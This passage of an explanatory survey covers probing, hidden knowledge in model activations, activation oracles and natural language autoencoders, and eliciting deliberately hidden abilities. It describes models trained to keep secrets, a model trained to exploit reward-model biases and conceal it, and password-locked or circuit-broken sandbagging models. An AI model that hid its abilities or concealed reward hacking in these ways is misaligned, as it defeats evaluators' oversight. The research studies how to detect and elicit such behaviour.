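On ELMo's first layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits and the random ones 515, a much larger difference than the one between the probe's accuracies, 97.5% and 91.9%. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the real tags still took fewer bits, 173 kilobits against 302, because the probe needed less data to learn them.

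A probe can also score well because most of the answer is easy to work out from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checks for this by training classifiers on a simple description of the input, without any access to the model. For Othello, the description recorded who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignored flips. A classifier using this description correctly labelled 80% of squares as black, white or empty. A linear probe on Othello-GPT scored only 74% with those labels, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. When "mine" and "yours" replaced black and white, the classifier scored 81% and the linear probe 99%, so the probe closed 92% of the gap between the classifier's score and a perfect one.

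Some other probes fail this check. Earlier researchers had used probes to predict users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Meta's Llama-2-Chat, with 94–98% accuracy. Garg found that a classifier using only short strings of letters and words from the conversations scored 92–98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy can't show whether the model represents them.

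### Information that is present but not used

These checks show what a probe can read, but not whether the model uses that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that the two can differ in image models trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes could read little about the count there.

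*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into many features, then ranked them twice, by how heavily a probe relied on them and by how strongly they affected the model's output. The two rankings overlapped only weakly. Removing features that ranked high on both changed the output much more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

One reason for the mismatch is chance. In a limited sample, even a pattern of activations that the model never uses will correlate slightly with the property in question, and a probe can rely on it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds this problem in linear probes fitted without a penalty on large weights. It recommends choosing the size of the penalty by how well edits based on the probe change the model's behaviour, rather than by the probe's accuracy, the usual criterion.

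The editing experiments on Othello-GPT show that the network uses the board, but it may also use other methods. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that this order often does not hold in the second half of a game, when the correct set of moves can appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. By then most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the board still worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors per case compared with 1.99 without the edit, so the network probably combines several methods.

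A model may use information for one task without being able to use it for others. Othello-GPT can only output probabilities for the next move, so no prompt will get it to draw the board or report who is ahead. It would need further training to report the board. It can predict legal moves, and it tracks the board as part of doing that. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, which covers internal states, tracking the board could still count as one of its capabilities.

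### Using the structure for a new task

If a model already represents the board, it should quickly learn new tasks that depend on the board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this on models they had trained to predict Othello moves. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled move sequences, and had it label other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that relies on the board position should give the same label to sequences that lead to the same board and often give different labels to sequences that lead to different boards.

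The transformer scored 0.70 for same boards and 0.62 for different boards, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An untrained transformer with the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning, so learning to predict moves had not helped. The trained models tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned models to output the board itself, the models often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the correct one.

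These results are consistent with the earlier probe results, because they measure what a model generalises from after a hundred examples, and its activations may contain much more. Since the original training rewarded only move prediction, fine-tuning may first pick up the features closest to that task. But the results are evidence against assuming that a model can use the board position for any new task just because a probe can read it from the activations.

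The kind of games in the training data also matters. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work by Vafa on the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. That version could predict a move after one opening but reject the same move after another opening that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Yet the nonlinear probes had correctly classified over 90% of squares in that version too.

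The version trained on random games is more consistent but still imperfect. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it assigns to illegal moves rises during a game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. They also trained linear probes that could detect from its activations whether a move in the input was legal and, if not, which rule it broke.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test in physics. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a star, and it predicted their positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers used a program to search for formulas that fitted the model's predictions. It found a different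 formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none was Newton's. A comparison model given the true masses and positions did recover Newton's law.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of this failure to the data format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each a separate token, so at the start of training the model treated neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. A linear probe on the trained model's token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, the model can't work out the distance r in Newton's law.

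Liu and colleagues trained transformers on continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. When these models were given a long stretch of the orbit, they learned to fit an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler had done. When they were given only the last few positions, their activations came to represent the gravitational force. Both methods can predict where the planet goes next, so accurate predictions alone don't show which one a model has learned.

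## Facts that a model encodes but does not state

Researchers could train probes on Othello-GPT because the rules of the game give the correct label for every square. Most questions people put to a language model come without such labels. Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to do without them in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relying on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-or-no question they wrote two versions, x⁺ ending in "yes" and x⁻ ending in "no", and ran the model on both. They then trained a linear probe p on the activations to minimise

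L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

averaged over all questions. The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could manage that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the other term penalises it unless one of the versions gets a probability of 0. On average over six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was 4 points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when a misleading prompt made a model answer wrongly.

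But the loss doesn't depend on which answers are true. Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that other features can minimize it equally well. Let h be 1 if a question has some arbitrary property, such as mentioning a place, and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs h for x⁺ and 1 − h for x⁻ has a loss of zero. In practice, the feature a probe learns depends on which features stand out in the activations. When the researchers added a fictional character's opinion to each text, the probe could learn to predict the opinion instead of the correct answer.

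Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used labeled answers to train probes to predict whether an answer the model had just given was wrong. The signal was strongest at the tokens of the answer itself. Some models repeatedly gave a wrong answer even though a probe could pick out the right one from a set of samples. But the probes transferred poorly from one kind of question to another, which suggests that they weren't detecting a single general signal of truth.

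### Measuring knowledge by ranking answers

A probe that detects errors may be reading only how uncertain the model is, and a model can register that an answer is wrong without having the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore compare many possible answers to the same question. They define knowledge relative to a scoring function S, which uses the model to give each answer a number. For a question q,

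K(q; S) = (1/|Ω|) Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)]

where Ω is the set of all pairs of a correct answer a and an incorrect answer ã, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. K is thus the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A model has full knowledge of the fact, by this measure, if K = 1.

Here is an invented example for the question "What is the capital of Australia?"

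| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Score from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | no | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Canberra | yes | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Melbourne | no | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Canberra, ACT | yes | 0.01 | 0.60 |

Two correct and two incorrect answers make four pairs. Output probability ranks only one pair correctly, "Canberra" over "Melbourne", so K = 1/4. The scores from activations rank all four correctly, so K = 1, even though the model would most often say "Sydney". Gekhman and colleagues call it hidden knowledge when a score based on the model's internal computation ranks answers better than any score based on its output probabilities.

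The researchers tested three output-based scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer. They trained the probe on other questions of the same kinds, mostly ones the model could answer, and kept the test facts out of the probe's training data.

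The test had about 1,700 questions on who is married to whom, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which record label an artist belongs to. The models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all fine-tuned for conversation. Each model produced 1,000 sampled answers per question, and another language model judged which were correct. In all twelve combinations of model and question type, the probe gave a higher average K than any of the output-based scores. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

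Asking the model to judge whether an answer was correct always worked better than measuring how likely the model was to generate it. Asking a model to check a candidate answer can therefore reveal much of what it knows but doesn't state. For Llama, this accounts for most of the difference between what the model encodes and what it states.

### Answers that never came out in 1,000 samples

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the correct answer to the list. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% when they also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

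If an answer had even a 0.3% chance of appearing in each sample, there would be only about a 5% chance of it never appearing in 1,000 samples. Judged by sampling alone, then, the models practically lacked these answers.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. It gave "Volvo" 1.2% and never generated "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset. Two of the answers were correct and four were incorrect, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probability of generating an answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, the "True" question did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

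However, K measures only how answers rank against each other. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 0.465 probability of being correct and "Volvo" a 0.080 probability, so a threshold of 0.5 applied to each answer separately would have rejected both.

The comparison also somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled examples and the score from the "True" question involved no training. The researchers used only one phrasing of each question. Their definition requires the internal score to beat every possible output-based score, but they could test only three, so a better way of asking might narrow the gap. Still, a linear probe can't work out who makes a bus from the words alone. Unless it found some surface clue to correctness, the information must have come from the model.

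The probe improved accuracy modestly, from 21.2% when the models took the most likely token at each step to 23.7% when the probe chose among the 1,000 samples. When the correct answer was always among the candidates, the probe picked it 32.0% of the time. Most of that potential improvement was out of reach because the models didn't generate the answers that the probe would have picked.

### Models trained to keep a secret

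Nobody knows why Gemma can't produce "Volvo Buses", or exactly what it encodes about the B58. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, removed the uncertainty about what a model knows by fine-tuning models to use a particular piece of information while denying that they had it. Unlike the password-protected models, which hide an ability, these hide a fact:

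- The Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it. The word itself doesn't appear in their training data.
- The User Gender models give advice suited to a man or a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. They had to infer it from the advice in their training data.
- The Secret Side Constraint model follows an extra instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, without revealing what it says.

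A smaller language model acted as auditor and had to guess the secret. In the harder version of the test, the researchers asked the models for the secret outright, and the models usually refused. The most effective method, which needed no access to activations, was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Having the model write the user's next message also worked, perhaps because the model had learned secrecy only for its own side of the conversation. With these methods, the auditor was right over 90% of the time about gender and about the encoded instruction.

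Reading activations helped less, though it still usually beat guessing from the conversation alone. One such method, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to activations from a middle layer and lists the tokens that score highest. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many features that people can often interpret. The same kinds of readings from the original model, before the secret training, didn't help the auditor, except slightly for Base64, which the original model could already partly decode.

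Almost no method recovered the secret word on Taboo when the prompts asked for it directly. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse without using its secret, so the secret may be missing from the activations even though it is in the weights. A probe or logit lens can therefore miss knowledge that would appear in the activations under a different prompt.

How a test model is trained also affects how easily its secret can be found. In an earlier draft, the researchers hadn't mixed unrelated conversations into the training data for Taboo and User Gender. The narrow training left traces of the secret throughout the activations, which made the activation-based methods look unrealistically good. Even the improved models learned their secrets in a single round of fine-tuning, so those secrets may still be easier to extract than one learned in ordinary training.

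### Asking questions about activations

A linear probe answers only the question it was trained on, and a logit lens gives only a list of tokens. *LatentQA* introduced a more flexible approach, in which a language model learns to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will read. Its prompt has a question and some placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder the researchers add an activation v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h:

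h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the added part is always as large as h itself.

The training set has about a million examples, each a question with a known answer. Some are about instructions that the other model had received, some are yes-or-no questions such as whether a review is positive, and in others the oracle must give the words just before or after the place where the activations came from. Researchers hope the oracle will also give correct answers where nobody has labels.

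On the secret-keeping models, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations, and scored 59% on the encoded instruction, compared with 52%. The oracle was a copy of the model from before the secret training and had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, so it can't have had the Taboo word stored as a secret in its own weights.

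For most questions, an oracle's correct answer about a model's activations doesn't by itself show that the model encodes a fact it hasn't stated. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that descriptions of activations often reflect the describing model's knowledge of the world rather than the target model's. An oracle can also reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. If the text says that a user is a nurse, a correct answer about the user's job shows only that the activations encode the text.

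### Translating an activation into text and back

A question can also prompt a false answer. If a researcher asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, an oracle may simply guess yes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that needs neither questions nor labelled answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor R turns that text back into an activation. Training reduces the average squared error

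L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor is trained in the ordinary way on pairs of texts and activations. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. Results are reported as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/E‖h − h̄‖², where L is the mean squared reconstruction error and h̄ is the average activation. This fraction is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average and 1 if it reproduces every activation exactly.

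With no other guidance, the verbalizer produces nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning rather than in a private code that the two parts developed.

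The researchers also tested whether editing the NLA's text would change the target model's behaviour to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's text at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the text had captured part of what the model used.

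Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder test, on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. The model had learned about the biases from documents describing an invented study. An automated auditor, without access to the data that had implanted the behaviour, had to find out that the model encoded information about these biases. It succeeded 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

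The NLA began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained information from the same documents. When the invented study appeared in its text, the information may have come from the verbalizer's weights rather than from the activation. Either source is enough for an auditor who only wants to know what is in the weights, but the uncertainty makes the text weaker evidence of what the model was computing at that moment.

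### Invented details

NLA texts often contain false statements. In the couplet example, one quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the input. For a passage on Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often correct than specific details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but an average difference is a poor way to check any single claim.

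The training objective explains part of the problem, because the reconstruction score mostly rewards a text for being distinctive enough to identify its activation, even if its details are wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a text could be matched to its own activation rather than to others, and the correct text won all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were fluent texts with one, two or four claims made false, the correct text won only 56–64% of comparisons, where chance is 50%.

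More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, while Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased. Chen limited the increase with an alternative method, which models the whole range of activations that would fit a text and trains the verbalizer with an estimate of how likely the actual activation is given its text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended NLAs to use activations from several layers and positions, work better on long transcripts, and make fewer false claims. They also found that long training could make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks, although performance on every task improved early on.

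False claims about the input are easy to catch by reading the input, but claims about a model's unstated beliefs can't be checked this way. NLA texts suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that this measure falls when test prompts become more realistic and rises when the researchers steer the model towards thinking it is in a test. These results support using the measure to compare situations, but the 26% depends on arbitrary choices, such as how many tokens the researchers sampled.

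Anthropic now puts more weight on monitoring activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published in December, describes the company's interpretability team moving away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work, towards research that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output reveals less. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

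### When encoded knowledge counts as a capability

When Gekhman and colleagues' models are given a correct answer among wrong ones, their activations separate it from the rest, even for facts the models never state. Harding and Sharadin's definition could cover this ability to recognise the answer, as it could cover Othello-GPT's tracking of the board. The ability does not extend to answering the question, because the researchers had to supply the correct answer in the experiment.

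When a fact can be picked out only with a probe, whether that counts as a usable capability depends on the number of candidate answers. Someone who wants to know which company makes a bus can list every bus manufacturer and use the probe to pick one. Finding a person's spouse this way among eight billion people is impractical unless something else narrows the list, even if the activations encode both facts equally well.

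It is also hard to show that no practical prompt would bring a fact out. The secret-keeping models refused direct questions, but most revealed their secrets when researchers wrote the first few words of the reply. Gekhman and colleagues sampled a thousand answers to each question but didn't vary its wording, so a different prompt might bring out some of the answers their models never stated.

Unlearning is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. If so, a low score on questions about cyberattacks shows only that the model no longer states the facts under that test, and anyone with the weights could still try to recover them.

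## Models with deliberately hidden abilities: which methods recover them

Like tests after unlearning, elicitation methods can't rule out that a model has more ability than they reveal. If better prompting raises a model's score from 30% to 50%, the scores don't show whether 50% is the model's limit or another method would reach 80%. To measure how much a method misses, researchers need a model whose real ability they already know, which they can get by hiding an ability in a model themselves.

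### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Their training examples followed two patterns:

password + question + password → a strong model's answer

question → a weak model's answer

The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the researchers added other text, such as a remark about swordfish, so that the model would respond only to the real password.

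A locked model's score with the password shows what it can do, while an ordinary test would find only its score without the password. Greenblatt and colleagues tried to close the gap between the two scores without using the password. *Password-locked models*, a forum post from Redwood Research, gives two reasons for studying such models: to find out how well evaluations work on models that "aren't trying", and how well an organisation could hide what its models can do.

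| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Pythia-1B |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B |

The researchers first trained the weak models to attempt each task, so without the password a locked model seems to attempt the task and do it badly.

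### What demonstrations recovered

Fine-tuning on good answers worked well with very few examples. On the three tasks with long answers, repeated training on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. MMLU took a few hundred. Each MMLU answer is one of four letters, which carries at most two bits of information and is easy to memorise, while a whole program shows much more about the kind of answer wanted.

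With enough good demonstrations, the locked models scored nearly as well without the password as with it on every task except explaining errors. The demonstrations for that task were reference explanations, but the strong model had learned it partly by reinforcement learning, which likely explains the gap because reinforcement learning worked better than fine-tuning on those explanations. When the researchers used the strong model's own answers as demonstrations instead, this gap closed too.

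The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models fine-tuned on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often stayed far below their real ability, however many answers they were trained on. Developers use this kind of fine-tuning when arguing that a model is safe to release, and Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities using demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their result weakens the conclusions of such tests.

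Demonstrations from one part of a task usually unlocked the rest. On MATH, training on a single branch of mathematics or a single level of difficulty worked as well as training on the full range. Transfer between MMLU subjects was less consistent. Training also transferred between programming and mathematics, even when each domain had its own password, though the separate locks were weaker to begin with. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that giving correct answers in general may be a more prominent pattern in the model than giving correct answers in a single subject such as biology.

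In another version, the researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish. The model saw no correct Spanish solutions during this locking, but a few were later enough to make it solve Spanish problems correctly.

In one check, fine-tuning the locked model on the weak model's answers slightly improved it on two of the four tasks, even though it was already giving those bad answers. Some of these locks are therefore fragile enough that almost any further training can loosen them. Greenblatt and colleagues judge the effect too small to explain their main results.

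### Rewards without demonstrations

If nobody can write good demonstrations but a program can recognise correct answers, researchers can use reinforcement learning instead. In one method, expert iteration, the locked model attempted 640 problems, and the researchers kept the best 64 answers and fine-tuned the model on them. They repeated this 50 times. In another method, which ran for 12 rounds, the model wrote two answers to each of 1,100 problems, and the researchers trained it to favour the correct answer over the incorrect one.

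Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and explaining errors, but only when the weak model that the locked model imitated was good enough. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model already sometimes produces. Pythia-1B solves so few MATH problems that a model imitating it rarely gave a correct answer to reward, and recovery was much poorer. When the locked model imitated random text, reinforcement learning didn't work at all. A short round of fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations often helped, because the model then gave some correct answers that reinforcement learning could reward.

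### A stronger way of hiding

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues made the hidden abilities harder to find by adapting circuit-breaking, which other researchers had developed as a safeguard. The technique trains a model to keep its usual activations on ordinary text but shift them in an unrelated (orthogonal) direction on chosen text. They applied the shift to prompts without the password, which disrupts the model's normal processing of the question rather than just making it imitate a weaker model.

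Prompting brought out the hidden ability of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but steering did not. The prompting methods included solved examples and prefilled answers, where researchers write the start of the model's reply. Only fine-tuning brought out the coding ability mentioned earlier, which was in a circuit-broken model. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to use it.

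But fine-tuning doesn't always come first. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested several methods on the same two kinds of model, each built from a Mistral base model and from a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. These are the accuracies on multiple-choice questions:

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
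|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

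The last row is Niyigaba and colleagues' own method. It trains a few numbers for some of the model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

On the password-locked models, simple prompting did far better than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because the fine-tuning used too few demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions, while Niyigaba and colleagues mention using four and sixteen, and their fine-tuning results varied widely between runs. On the circuit-broken base model, prefilling the answer gave 60.8% accuracy, while giving five solved examples did barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. An evaluator who tried only the solved examples would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing.

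### Artificial locks and natural failures

Researchers build locked models because they know of few natural cases in which a model clearly has an ability but fails to show it. The results apply to those cases only if artificial hiding works in a similar way, and Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it does. A locked model can follow one simple rule (check for the password), while a natural failure may depend on the context in complicated ways. The locked models also still produced some correct answers, which reinforcement learning could reward. The researchers had also trained the strong behaviour into the model shortly before, so it may be unusually easy to recover. A name like "Volvo Buses", which Gemma never produced in 1,000 samples, may be much harder to recover than an answer that a locked model was trained to give.

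Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether a lock added by fine-tuning is easier to undo than one learned from the start. They used small transformers that apply a series of simple functions to a list of digits. Some learned the functions before the lock, while others learned both together. The models locked from the start needed 2 to 4 times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the total was still small. The difference was therefore not enough to change the main conclusion, at least on this toy task. They still consider their results less informative about accidental failures than about intentional hiding. A model may also underperform deliberately, and Niyigaba and colleagues note that the probes used to detect this work differently from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

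### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

A locked model has the hidden ability by design. But when a model stops showing an ability after ordinary fine-tuning, researchers have to find out whether the training removed the ability or only masked it.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that count letters. One model learned mainly to count the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a. The model could succeed by counting a as before and adding one. It failed on strings without this pattern, which suggests it had learned the shortcut. The researchers call such a small change on top of an old ability a wrapper.

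Fine-tuning usually hid the model's ability to count a's without erasing it. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability, and a linear probe could still read the number of a's from the model's activations. The main exception was a model that had seen very few b's in its first training. Fine-tuning damaged its ability to count a's when the learning rate was higher, which means larger changes to the weights at each step.

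They then ran a more realistic test on models that write short children's stories. After teaching the models to include plot twists, they fine-tuned them to stop, and finally trained them to write twists again. A control model had never seen a story with a twist. The table compares it with two models that started from the same rate after the twist-removing training:

| Model | Start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
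|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists removed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The figures are the share of generated stories with a twist. Models that had already learned to write twists relearned the skill faster than the control, although the control eventually caught up. The evidence is fairly rough, because nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each comes from only about 16 stories.

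### Unlearned facts that come back

If an attacker retrains a model on the facts it was supposed to forget, a high score on those facts afterwards proves little, because the training may have taught them again. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others. Knowing the year of one historical event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if the model recalls years it wasn't retrained on, they must still have been in its weights.

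They also define what complete removal would mean. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let U(θ) be the model's weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organisation had been founded in a different year, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it from the accuracy on the untouched facts after retraining.

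They tested Llama-3-8B on dates of twentieth-century events, on MMLU, and on a set of questions about hazardous topics. Each set had five groups of 157 questions, and they retrained on four groups and tested on the fifth. Their three unlearning methods were training in reverse on the unwanted facts, disrupting the model's activations on related text (a method called RMU), and training on wrong answers. The measure was

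recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so most of the knowledge had remained in the weights. Accuracy often came back even when the unlearning had been aggressive enough to make the model worse at everything else.

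Facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, the birth years of invented people, were harder to recover after two of the three unlearning methods. The recovery rate was below 35%, and guessing among the four options would give at least 25%, so very little had come back. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts in a shallower way that is easier to reverse. If so, unlearning studies that use freshly added facts will overstate how well their methods work.

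As a control, the researchers also took a model that had never learned any of the birth years and retrained it on some of them. Its accuracy on the rest was at most 31.2%, so retraining on some birth years does little to help a model guess others.

Failing to recover the facts wouldn't prove they were removed. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, and retraining on some would then not expose the rest. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because training on some programming problems teaches the model things that help with others.

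### Knowledge left out of training

The alternative to unlearning is to keep the material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed the 8–9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list. A milder version passed some of these documents to a classifier, which restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the models' other abilities were not noticeably worse.

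A model can score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test for this knowledge by always choosing the longest answer, without knowing any of the facts. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test that showed each answer without the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

Further training distinguished the filtered models from models whose knowledge was only masked. Earlier safeguards, which developers add to a finished model, had failed within several hundred training steps or fewer, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit-breaking, one of the earlier safeguards, but it left the filtered models' scores on the topic unchanged. The Wikipedia articles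 didn't teach the missing facts, so when the circuit-broken model could use those facts again, that was good evidence that it had kept them.

Filtering removes facts more reliably than it removes the ability to use them. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did well on the questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

It is harder to say how long the effect lasts as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from training data, which worked better in larger models. Their largest model's loss on medical text was similar to that of a model trained with 7,000 times less computation. But according to Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, retraining in the same experiments could bring the filtered models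 back to the unfiltered level with less than 0.2% of the original number of training tokens, and this share fell as models grew.

### Relearning speed as a test

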